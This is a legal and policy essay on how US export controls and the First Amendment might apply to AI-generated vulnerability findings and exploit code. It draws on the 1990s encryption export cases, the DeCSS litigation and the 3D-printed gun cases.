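# Controlling what a dual-use AI produces: export law, free speech and exploit code

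## What a model's output is and where the law can act

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can read a program's source code and point out flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. People have hunted for vulnerabilities by hand for decades, to repair them or to break in. Models now do much of this work for anyone with an account, and governments have begun to ask whether the law should restrict the models.

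A government that wants to control what a dual-use AI model produces can act at three points. It can control the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. It can control access to a model that runs on its developer's own machines. Or it can control the output, meaning the text, source code or finished program that the model returns to a particular user. Output control sounds like the most precise option, since in principle it leaves the model's harmless uses untouched. In the United States, it also involves two bodies of law. Export control treats some information as goods that need a licence to leave the country, and the First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech.

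### One finding, four outputs

Take an invented case. A small open-source library, whose code anyone may read and reuse, unpacks compressed files, and thousands of other programs rely on it. An engineer gives the code to a model, asks for a security review and gets back four things:

1. A description, in plain English, of a flaw in the way the library handles damaged files.
2. A patch: a few changed lines of code that remove the flaw.
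3. A proof of concept: a short program, in source code, that makes the library crash and so shows that the flaw is real.
4. A working exploit in compiled form, which means that software has already translated the source code into instructions a computer runs directly. Whoever starts it can take over a machine that still uses the unrepaired library.

All four are useful to both defenders and attackers, though only the exploit looks like a weapon. The description locates the flaw, which helps the library's maintainer repair it and an attacker target it. The patch has to be public for users to install it, but anyone can then compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, while machines that haven't been updated remain vulnerable. The proof of concept shows the maintainer that the bug is real before they spend time looking for it, but it also gives an attacker a head start.

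Even exploit code has legitimate uses. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. The model raised few false alarms. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI attributed this partly to the model's skill with exploits, because a flaw it can exploit must be real. Two of the companies with access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also noted that the model could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to repair.

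Whether a finding serves defence or attack depends mostly on who has it first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the private version of Mythos to patch their software before anyone could exploit the flaws, and that a few weeks' lead may have been all that defenders needed. A rule that kept the exploit from attackers for those weeks would do some good, but keeping the same file from the software's maintainer would do harm.

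Epoch AI pooled about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, the count of serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a code library that had already been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The skill has since spread to open-weight models, whose weights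 anyone may download. In October 2026 the best of these was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed it where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. The same series found American adults no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, though it measured harm to individuals, not companies.

In ExploitGym, one of those benchmarks, a model receives a description of a flaw, drawn from a set of 898 real vulnerabilities, and has to write the exploit. This tests the step from the first output in the example to the fourth. As models get better at that step, a rule that restricts exploits but lets descriptions circulate freely achieves less, at least against someone who has their own capable model.

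### Export control in outline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports of technology and other items, mainly through the Commerce Department, as Congress's audit office, GAO, set out in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. BIS lists controlled items on the Commerce Control List. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on its destination, recipient and intended use. The State Department runs separate rules for weapons and related technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

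Neither set is limited to physical goods. The EAR also cover "technology", roughly the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and giving it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"). The EAR generally don't cover information that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that controlling such information would be futile and would burden research and public debate. BIS can also act quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which notifies it that a transaction now needs a licence, without making a general rule or inviting public comment.

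### Weights, access or output

Weights fit these rules most easily because they are a definite thing that a company can send abroad. They are also the worst thing to lose, because someone who holds them can more easily remove the developer's safeguards, and BIS has warned that after even one diversion it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading worldwide. But the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when a company serves a model over the internet, the weights never leave its servers, so a control on them does not affect ordinary users. The engineer in the example could collect all four outputs from another continent without violating the control. It could instead affect the developer's own foreign staff, some of whom may be the researchers best placed to fix the problem. It also comes too late for weights that someone has already published.

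For a while the United States had such a control on paper. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the control list. It required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, BIS's rough proxy for capability. BIS would presume refusal for exports outside a group of close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models, closed models less capable than the best open one, and most foreign staff of American developers. It put no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff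 not to enforce it. A year later, GAO recorded that the text was still in the regulations. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the threshold would have missed them.

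Controls on access to a model reach much further. They stop attackers from using it, but they also stop engineers and the far larger number of people who want help with a spreadsheet. The US order of June 2026 restricted access to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. The legal basis for controlling access is also less firm. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use of a model is an "export" at all, because regulators have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to remote access to controlled technology. The November 2026 rule restricts one kind of remote use indirectly, by requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts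 of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Restrictions on a developer's service do not affect people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

Controlling outputs would let the engineer keep her account, and probably her patch, but not the exploit. The EAR's definition of technology is a plausible legal basis for such control. Rozenshtein thinks the definition "arguably" covers what a model writes about tools for cyberattack. Just Security argues more confidently that export law can apply to outputs, because the definitions depend on what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. That seems right as a reading of the words, but it establishes only that an output can be technology. Whether a given description or program is the technology of an item on the list is a separate question, which is difficult to answer for software flaws.

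Controlling outputs is difficult because a model answers in seconds, while an expert may need hours to decide whether one document falls under export control. That decision can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A filter would also have to distinguish a software maintainer from an attacker when both type the same request. A filter that is too strict blocks outputs that defenders need, while one that lets restricted outputs through gives the government a reason to return to controlling access. According to Rozenshtein, a worry about particular outputs could justify cutting off all foreign users only if the developer's safeguards do not work. The choice between output control and access control therefore depends heavily on how well the filters work.

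### When the output is speech

A description of a software flaw is writing, so a rule that forbids someone to send it raises a constitutional question as well as a regulatory one. The First Amendment binds the government, so a company that declines to write exploits for its customers raises no First Amendment issue, but an official who orders it to decline may. Courts distinguish coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies, from protection, which is whether it makes a particular restriction unlawful. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to a rule that singles out speech because of its content, and the government must then show that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule that has some other aim but burdens speech incidentally. Under that test, the interest must be important and the burden no greater than the interest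 substantially requires. Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule or order that stops speech before it occurs.

An export licence has the form of a prior restraint, since the exporter must ask permission first and may be refused. A model presumably has no speech rights, so a free speech objection would have to come from the company that supplies the output or the user who wants to receive it. Free speech law almost certainly covers a plain-English description of an exploit, and banning one because of what readers could learn looks like a ban based on content. The government has a much stronger case for restricting a compiled exploit. Hardly anyone can read it, it works without persuading anybody, and officials can defend a rule against it as a rule about what the program does to other people's computers. Proof-of-concept source code complicates both arguments, because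 programmers read it to learn how something works but can also compile it into a working tool. American judges faced the same problem with encryption software in the 1990s.

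## Encryption code and the export fights of the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For a long time its main users were governments and armies, but by the 1990s ordinary computers could run it, and companies and private citizens wanted it. The United States still regulated it as a weapon. Under ITAR, exporters needed a State Department licence for anything on the Munitions List, which included cryptographic software along with tanks and body armour. Officials openly said they restricted exports because American intelligence agencies could read less as more foreigners used strong encryption.

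The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. The State Department allowed companies to export weak products but seldom licensed software that the government could not easily break.

### PGP on the internet and on paper

In June 1991 Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, appeared on Usenet, a worldwide set of online discussion groups. Philip Zimmermann, the American programmer who wrote it, had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill included a resolution that makers of communications systems should give the government a way to read messages. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether anyone had broken export law. They closed the case in January 1996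 without charging anybody.

Prosecutors gave no reasons for dropping the Zimmermann case. In *News Release*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), suggested that his client might not have broken the law. He also suggested that prosecutors might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. The prosecutor, William Keane, gave the *Wall Street Journal* a similar warning, which McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*: "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." The best-known encryption case of the decade thus produced no ruling. By the end of 1996, new rules had addressed one of the doubts Dubois raised by defining "export" to include posting encryption software where people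 abroad could download it, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions.

MIT Press had meanwhile published the complete source code of Zimmermann's PGP as a book, for readers to scan back into a computer. The State Department had already let a printed book containing encryption code leave the country, and Zimmermann reasoned in his *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that officials would find it politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library. PGP Inc. did the same with version 5.0 in 1997. A mailing-list contributor, Antonomasia (1997), described in *Text Formatting in Literary Works* how copies went legally to Europe, where people scanned the pages and recovered the code with character-recognition software. An earlier international version had not needed scanning because, according to the *pgp-faq*, its source code had left the United States illegally.

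### Karn's book and Karn's disk

The engineer Philip Karn tested whether export rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with more than a hundred pages of source code. The department answered within three weeks that its licensing rules didn't apply to the book. Karn then asked about a disk holding the same code, and the department classed it as a defence article.

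In its final letter to Karn, the State Department (1995) explained the difference by what the disk could do. Technical data, it argued, is information about how to make or operate a defence article. The disk, by contrast, held software, because a user could compile the source code "with little effort" and use it to encrypt files. On this view, the department was regulating a product, and its decision did not depend on any ideas on the disk.

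Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered his source code. It found the control content-neutral because the government was concerned about intelligence gathering, not about anything Karn wanted to express. The judge therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and held that the control passed. Karn objected that the control achieved nothing, and his amended complaint alleged that compiled versions of several of the algorithms were already on internet sites outside the United States. The judge declined to weigh this, reasoning that the dangers of spreading encryption were a foreign policy question for the President.

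The judge also found it rational to control export of the disk but not the book, because Karn conceded that turning printed code into working encryption took more time and effort. That distinction would weaken as scanning got easier, and it depended on a judge accepting the government's account of the danger. Karn appealed, and in January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the dispute back for reconsideration of his administrative law claim, because responsibility for encryption had just moved to another department (*Decision in Karn Case*, 1997). The court did not rule on his free speech claim.

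### Bernstein and the licence to publish

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper, in C source code, and later in English instructions that translated the code almost line by line. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, it replied that he needed one for all three. In 1995, after he sued, the department dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the instructions.

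Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make fun of the government. The export rules controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse. Bernstein showed that a programmer could build encryption around such a function. The code he submitted omitted the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one and compiled the result.

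A district judge ruled for Bernstein, first against the State Department's rules and then against the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her, two to one, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority had to decide whether he could challenge the licensing system as a whole without first applying for a licence. Supreme Court precedent allowed this if the system gave officials wide discretion and was closely enough connected to expression. The officials' discretion was obviously wide, because they could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them no further guidance.

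The majority found source code expressive because cryptographers write it for one another to read, much as mathematicians write equations, and it states a method more precisely than English does. The government answered that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can control a machine directly. The judges doubted this, since someone must compile the code first, and they also thought the principle dangerous. If "one drop" of function removed constitutional protection, they reasoned, the government could censor speech as soon as computers obeyed spoken commands.

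A licensing system that restrains speech can be constitutional if it has strict procedural limits. The official must decide within a short fixed period, and a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whether the government must always go to court itself to defend the refusal. The encryption rules met neither the deadline requirement nor the review requirement. Agencies had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause the direct and immediate harm to national security that can justify a prior restraint.

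The majority called its holding narrow. It did not say that all software is expressive, expressed no opinion on compiled (object) code, and did not decide whether the rules were aimed at content. A more carefully designed licensing system might have survived. The judges accepted that the Commerce Department could have controlled compiled programs separately, but the regulations' definitions did not separate the categories, and the judges refused to rewrite them. The ruling against the source code rules therefore also applied to the rest. Anyone drafting controls on AI outputs has reason to define source code and compiled code separately.

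Judge Nelson dissented. He conceded that academics exchange code to discuss ideas, but thought the majority had treated this occasional use as the normal one. Most people who want encryption code, he argued, want to encrypt things, and a few keystrokes turn source code into a working program. He would have treated exporting it as conduct and left Bernstein to argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him. Judge Bright joined the majority but thought Nelson's view had merit and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

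The disagreement was never resolved. On 30 September 1999 the full Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) and withdrew the panel's opinion. A withdrawn opinion is not binding, even in the western states the court covers. The full court never replaced it, because the government loosened the rules first.

### Junger and the musical score

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 he submitted five for classification, and the Commerce Department found that four fell under the export controls. It allowed the printed first chapter of his textbook to be exported without a licence, but said that an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled software. The trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption source code is "inherently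 functional" and that people mostly export it to transfer a capability.

The Sixth Circuit reversed this in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Since programmers use source code in the same way, the judges held that the First Amendment covers it. The code's function mattered only to the later question of whether the government could still regulate it.

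The court discussed intermediate scrutiny and stressed that the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule reduced them "in a direct and material way". It also accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in speech. But because the rules had changed in January 2000, it sent the case back without ruling on whether the old controls or the new ones were valid. The trial judge first had to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules as a whole.

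*Junger* is the only surviving appellate opinion on the encryption controls with a First Amendment holding, and it binds only the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The Third Circuit has since taken a narrower view in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which leaves purely functional code outside the First Amendment.

### From munition to published code

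On 15 November 1996, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) cited growing civilian use and the importance of the market to the American economy, but said exports still needed control. That December, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) brought the software under Commerce's rules but imposed new national security and foreign policy controls. The bureau, which later became BIS, denied encryption software several exemptions that applied to other software, including those for publicly available code and for products already available from foreign sources. Printed source code remained exempt from the controls, though officials reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan.

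The White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) let the Secretary of Commerce consider foreign products when deciding on a licence but did not require it. Clinton (1996) also directed in a memorandum that encryption should return to the Munitions List if a new export statute could not sustain adequate controls.

The larger change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let firms export any encryption product to foreign companies, individuals and other non-government users, and retail products to governments. In announcing the change, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) said it also relaxed restrictions on publicly available source code, including code posted on the internet. Foreign employees of American companies no longer needed licences to work on encryption in the United States. People who published source code had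 to notify the government but did not have to wait for permission.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2002) allowed mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to go to most destinations without a licence, but it still required a 30-day review first, as well as notification for published source code. BIS dropped most of those notification requirements in 2021. Published encryption source code and the programs compiled from it now generally fall outside the EAR. The author must still send a notice if the code uses non-standard cryptography, roughly a proprietary or unpublished method that no recognised standards body has adopted.

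### Why the government gave way

Bernstein's victory in May 1999 is the most obvious possible reason the government relaxed its encryption export rules, although the courts had not forced it to. The victory was recent when the administration announced its plans that September, and the final rule went further on source code than the announcement had. Bernstein and Junger were fighting over published source code, so the extra concession looks like a response to their lawsuits, although no official gave that as the reason. But the government had won Karn's case and the trial in Junger's, the full Ninth Circuit had set aside Bernstein's victory, and the Sixth Circuit did not rule on Junger's appeal until three months after the new rule appeared. A judgment about source code also would not have required the government to free finished commercial products, which was most of what the rule did.

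Commercial pressure explains those terms better. Clinton had named the market as a reason for change in 1996, and the 2000 rule helped companies with foreign customers, subsidiaries and staff. It kept the tightest control on specialised products for foreign governments. Intelligence agencies presumably most wanted to read those governments' communications, so the US seems to have deliberately given up control of the civilian market while keeping it over the sales that mattered most for intelligence.

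Foreign competition made that market harder to protect. *Encryption's Bounty*, a 1999 commentary, described business customers turning to suppliers in France and elsewhere. It also described American companies developing encryption overseas and importing it, which was legal. James Lewis, in a 2026 article for the think tank CEPA, draws the general lesson that misapplied export controls spur foreign competition. The evidence from the 1990s is only suggestive, because Karn's allegations never went to trial and the commentary gives no sales figures.

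PGP showed that the internet made a ban on copying free software very difficult to enforce. The government knew this in 1996, yet it responded by adding internet posting to the definition of an export, and it kept that policy for three more years. The difficulty of enforcement was therefore not enough by itself to make the government retreat. On balance, trade and foreign competition best explain why it relaxed the rules so broadly, and the lawsuits best explain why it treated published source code so generously.

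### What the controls delayed

The popular legal lesson from this history, that code is speech, is half right. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, invoked that principle again in 2026 against export controls on AI models. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but no appellate decision still in force struck down an encryption export control. In Karn's case, the judge assumed the code was speech and upheld the control anyway.

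The practical lesson is that nobody can control code. Almost from the start, export restrictions failed to keep PGP from people who were determined to have it. Zimmermann wrote in 1994 that his program had become the worldwide standard for encrypted email despite the restrictions. He had an interest in making that claim, but the government was itself investigating the program's spread overseas.

Most people, though, used whatever encryption came with their browser or office software, and for much of the 1990s American companies shipped weakened versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys. The January 2000 rule freed 56-bit products from most controls, but that was a small concession by then, because in 1998 a purpose-built machine had found a 56-bit key in under three days. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let an attacker force a modern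 browser into using breakable encryption.

The controls failed to keep strong encryption from motivated foreigners, but they probably delayed its adoption as the default for ordinary users, perhaps by several years. The exact delay can't be known because it depends on what companies would have sold and customers would have bought without the rules. Weak defaults were useful to intelligence agencies that read traffic in bulk. Muffett's *The PGPi scanning project* quotes a commenter who goes further, calling the government's retreat a tactical withdrawal after which it kept the internet insecure by other means. The review and notice requirements that remained after 2000 are consistent with a tactical withdrawal, but they don't establish that the government kept the internet insecure by other means.

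### From ciphers to exploits

Encryption software carries out a method called a cipher, which mostly protects the person who runs the software. Criminals and foreign armies can use it to hide their communications, but it does not break into anyone's computer. The Ninth Circuit's majority saw a public benefit in encryption itself, as a way to recover lost privacy. A cipher should stay secure after its method is published, because experts need to examine the method and only the key has to stay secret. An exploit, by contrast, acts on someone else's machine and loses much of its value once the owner installs a patch. The government might therefore find it easier to show a court the concrete harm that the Sixth Circuit asked for if the code is an exploit.

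The difference also affects what counts as success. The United States wanted to keep strong ciphers from foreigners for years, and a single leaked copy could defeat that aim permanently. A control on an exploit may need to last only the few weeks that defenders take to patch. The failure to contain PGP is weaker evidence against such a short delay than against a lasting ban, but it is still good evidence that a posted file is very hard to recall.

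AI models also weaken the distinction between paper and disk. The judge in Karn's case relied on the work needed to turn printed code into a running program, but a capable model may turn a description into an exploit in only minutes.

Of the four outputs in the compression library example, the plain-English description has the most support in the record. The State Department dropped its claim over Bernstein's paper and allowed the export of Schneier's book. But it did try to license Bernstein's English instructions, which the panel thought even closer to the core of the First Amendment than his code, though the opinion was later withdrawn. A detailed account of how to exploit the library would resemble those instructions more than the paper. The government defended the encryption controls by saying that it cared about what software did, not what readers learned. It would need a different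 argument to control a description, which has an effect only when someone learns from it.

The patch raises the same difficulty as source code. It removes the flaw, so there is no reason for a control based on function to cover it. Officials could restrict it only because of the information an attacker might gain by studying it.

The proof of concept most closely resembles Snuffle, because it is source code that conveys an idea to other programmers but is not a finished tool. Under *Junger* the First Amendment protects it, but a control could still pass intermediate scrutiny. A control would also be vulnerable if it required a licence before the code could be sent to the library's maintainer, gave officials broad discretion, set no deadline for a decision and allowed no review by a court, since those are the faults that the Bernstein panel found. Yet if a judge deferred to the President,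 as the judge in Karn's case did, the control could survive even if the same code were already available abroad.

Neither Bernstein nor Junger won a ruling that clearly protects the compiled exploit. The Bernstein panel left open whether object code is protected, and the Sixth Circuit's reasoning in Junger depended on programmers reading source code. The government's argument about function fits a file that takes over a computer better than it fitted Snuffle. But if the exploit's source code stayed unrestricted, an attacker could compile it with a few keystrokes, as the State Department and Judge Nelson both pointed out about encryption.

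## Court rulings on code that copies DVDs and prints guns

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether the First Amendment protects DeCSS, a program that defeats security someone else has installed. Such a program is closer to an exploit than any cipher is.

### How DeCSS worked

In 1997, film studios began selling films on DVDs scrambled with an encryption scheme called CSS. Licensed players held the keys that unscrambled a disc, and their makers had to keep those keys secret. In September 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed player, extracted the keys and used them to write a program called DeCSS. Johansen seems to have wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system for which nobody sold a licensed player. But anyone could use DeCSS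 to make an unscrambled copy of a film, almost as good as the original, then compress it and send it over the internet.

Johansen posted only the compiled program. Within months hundreds of websites offered DeCSS, some in compiled form and some as source code. One site belonged to Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. In November 1999 he wrote an article about the cracking of CSS and attached the program in both forms. He later testified that he did this because his readers wanted to see the evidence.

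Eight studios sued Corley in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 statute that bans trafficking in technology designed mainly to get around digital locks on copyrighted works. The Act exempts some encryption research and reverse engineering, but the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, found that none of the exemptions applied to Corley. When Kaplan issued a preliminary order against posting DeCSS, Corley took the program down, linked to other sites that still had it and urged more people to post it. After a trial, Kaplan permanently banned him from posting the program and from knowingly linking to it.

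### Who receives the code

The appeal judges accepted that code can be speech, even in compiled form, which experienced programmers can read with some effort. They reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same constitutional status as one in English. But most programs are instructions to a machine, which made the question difficult.

The same court had ruled on trading software a year earlier, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*. The defendants sold a program called Recurrence, which used currency prices to generate signals for buying and selling futures contracts. Federal regulators charged the sellers with failing to register as trading advisers, and the sellers replied that compulsory registration was a prior restraint on speech. They lost because they had marketed theiprogram by telling customers to obey its signals "with no second-guessing", and the judges held that a signal someone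 follows mechanically isn't speech in the constitutional sense. The government could require registration for the use the sellers intended, even though some customers would no doubt treat the signals as advice and make up their own minds.

In *Corley*, the Second Circuit built on *Vartuli* by looking at who receives the code. When a programmer uses code to instruct a computer, the First Amendment never applies. When a program addresses its user, as Recurrence did, the First Amendment applies only if the user's own mind or will is involved. *Vartuli* had not addressed code that one programmer sends to another, who can read it and learn from it. The court held that the First Amendment covers such code, so it covered DeCSS to the extent that Corley's readers could learn from the program.

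### Why the ban survived

First Amendment coverage did little to help Corley. The judges reasoned that DeCSS both conveyed information and performed a function, and that the ban concerned only the function. They compared the ban to one on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would not become a restriction on speech just because some of the keys had a slogan on them. Corley's lawyers compared code to a recipe or a blueprint. The judges disagreed, because a cook has to understand a recipe and decide to follow it, whereas a program may need only a click to run. The government had made much the same argument about encryption in Bernstein's case, where two of the three judges doubted it.

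Because the ban did not depend on the program's message, the court applied intermediate scrutiny. It found the government's interest in preventing unauthorised access to copyrighted films substantial and unrelated to suppressing ideas. To survive, the ban also had to avoid burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Congress could have punished only the people who copied films, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive method. The judges also expected Corley to produce at least some evidence of a less restrictive technical solution, but he produced none and suggested no way to publish the readable part of DeCSS without giving everyone a working tool.

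Kaplan had already answered the objection that code harms nobody until somebody chooses to run it. Once a tool for bypassing security is on the internet, he reasoned, the only rational assumption is that people will use it. Each recipient can also pass on perfect copies of both the tool and the films. The Second Circuit quoted his answer at length and adopted it. His answer seems at least as convincing for an exploit that takes over computers, although owners can patch their machines, which the studios could not do with discs they had already sold.

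Kaplan had been more cautious about links because he worried that website owners would stop linking to any site that might contain DeCSS. He required clear and convincing evidence that whoever posted a link knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked to it in order to spread it. The appeals court upheld the ban on Corley's links without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a strict test. It also declined to follow a California appeals court, which earlier that month had refused on free speech grounds to make another site operator take down DeCSS.

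The code kept spreading. Studio lawyers had written to many of the sites that posted DeCSS, but a number refused to remove it. Kaplan acknowledged in August 2000 that it was widely available, and the Second Circuit noted that it still was fifteen months later. Kaplan's order bound Corley and his company, and the judge could only hope that it would put others on notice. The evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy was indirect. Advertisements for pirated DVDs rose sharply after its release, and websites about compressing films recommended it.

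None of this counted against the ban. The judges in *Corley* thought the ban plainly served the government's interest and didn't ask how much piracy it would prevent. The Sixth Circuit in *Junger*, however, had wanted proof that a restriction on code reduces harm directly. If other courts follow *Corley*, the government could win a case over exploit code even if the code is already widely available online.

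### Kerr's objection

In a 2000 article, *Are We Overprotecting Code?*, the law professor Orin Kerr raised an objection that applies to both *Junger* and *Corley*. If source code is speech because it conveys ideas about programming, he argued, then all code is speech, because code always conveys information about itself. But objects and acts also convey information about themselves. Handing someone a padlock is a good way to show how it works, and robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob one, yet neither is speech.

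The Second Circuit replied in a footnote that code differs from a padlock because it uses a notation people can read. If this brought most computer programs under the First Amendment, the judges thought that followed from what programs are and was no reason to exclude them. This answers the padlock example fairly well, but it is less convincing for a large compiled program that hardly anyone will ever read, even if people could in principle.

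In another footnote, the judges noted that programs could already, if crudely, translate an English description into source code. They predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people, as AI models now routinely do. The judges saw this prospect as a reason to protect code, since the English was plainly protected. A government could argue from the same prospect that English a machine can carry out also has a function, which it may regulate as it does the function of code.

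### A plastic pistol and the export rules

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make on a 3D printer. The gun has no serial number, so police can't trace it. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether the files were technical data under ITAR. According to the Cato Institute's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep’t of State*, the government's theory was that posting the files was an export because foreigners could download them. Cato, a libertarian think tank that backed the company in court, objected that the government was restricting what Americans could tell other Americans.

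Defense Distributed removed the files and sued in 2015. A federal judge in Texas refused to suspend the restriction while the case went on. In 2016 a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, upheld that refusal, giving more weight to national security than to the company's temporary loss. It didn't decide whether the restriction violated the First Amendment. The law journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* criticises the majority for not addressing how much discretion the licensing system gave officials. The panel in Bernstein's case had considered that discretion an important fault.

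The State Department settled in June 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A group of states led by Washington sued within weeks, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the policy change. He later set it aside because the department had not followed the required administrative procedure. In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from ITAR to the EAR. The EAR generally does not cover published information, but the new rules made an exception for files posted online that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The states challenged that move too, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it. Six years of litigation over the federal rules ended without an appellate ruling on whether the files were speech.

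New Jersey had meanwhile stopped relying on the federal government. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed for publishing the files to the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to anyone in New Jersey, except registered or licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The company took its files offline after the threat and for several months mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives. It went back online in 2020 but screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. The company's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that its published files have been downloaded millions of times.

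The company also sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas, and the judge there transferred those claims to New Jersey. The Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was a mistake and had the Texas court ask for the case back, but the New Jersey court refused to return it.

### What the Third Circuit held

The Third Circuit decided the New Jersey appeal in the state's favor on 12 February 2026. The three judges agreed that code can be speech but refused to presume that it is. They held that anyone who invokes the First Amendment must show that the specific use restricted by the law communicates ideas. The First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

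To reach its decision, the Third Circuit reexamined the older cases, which lawyers often cite together for the idea that code is speech. The majority in Bernstein's case had relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to explain their work to one another. The Second Circuit had considered who receives the code and what they do with it. In the Third Circuit's reading, only *Junger* treated the mere possibility of expression as enough to make code speech. The court rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. It reasoned that composing and playing music are always expressive and that nobody has a purely functional use for a score, while code can make something happen that expresses nothing. The court also adopted Kerr's example of the bank robber.

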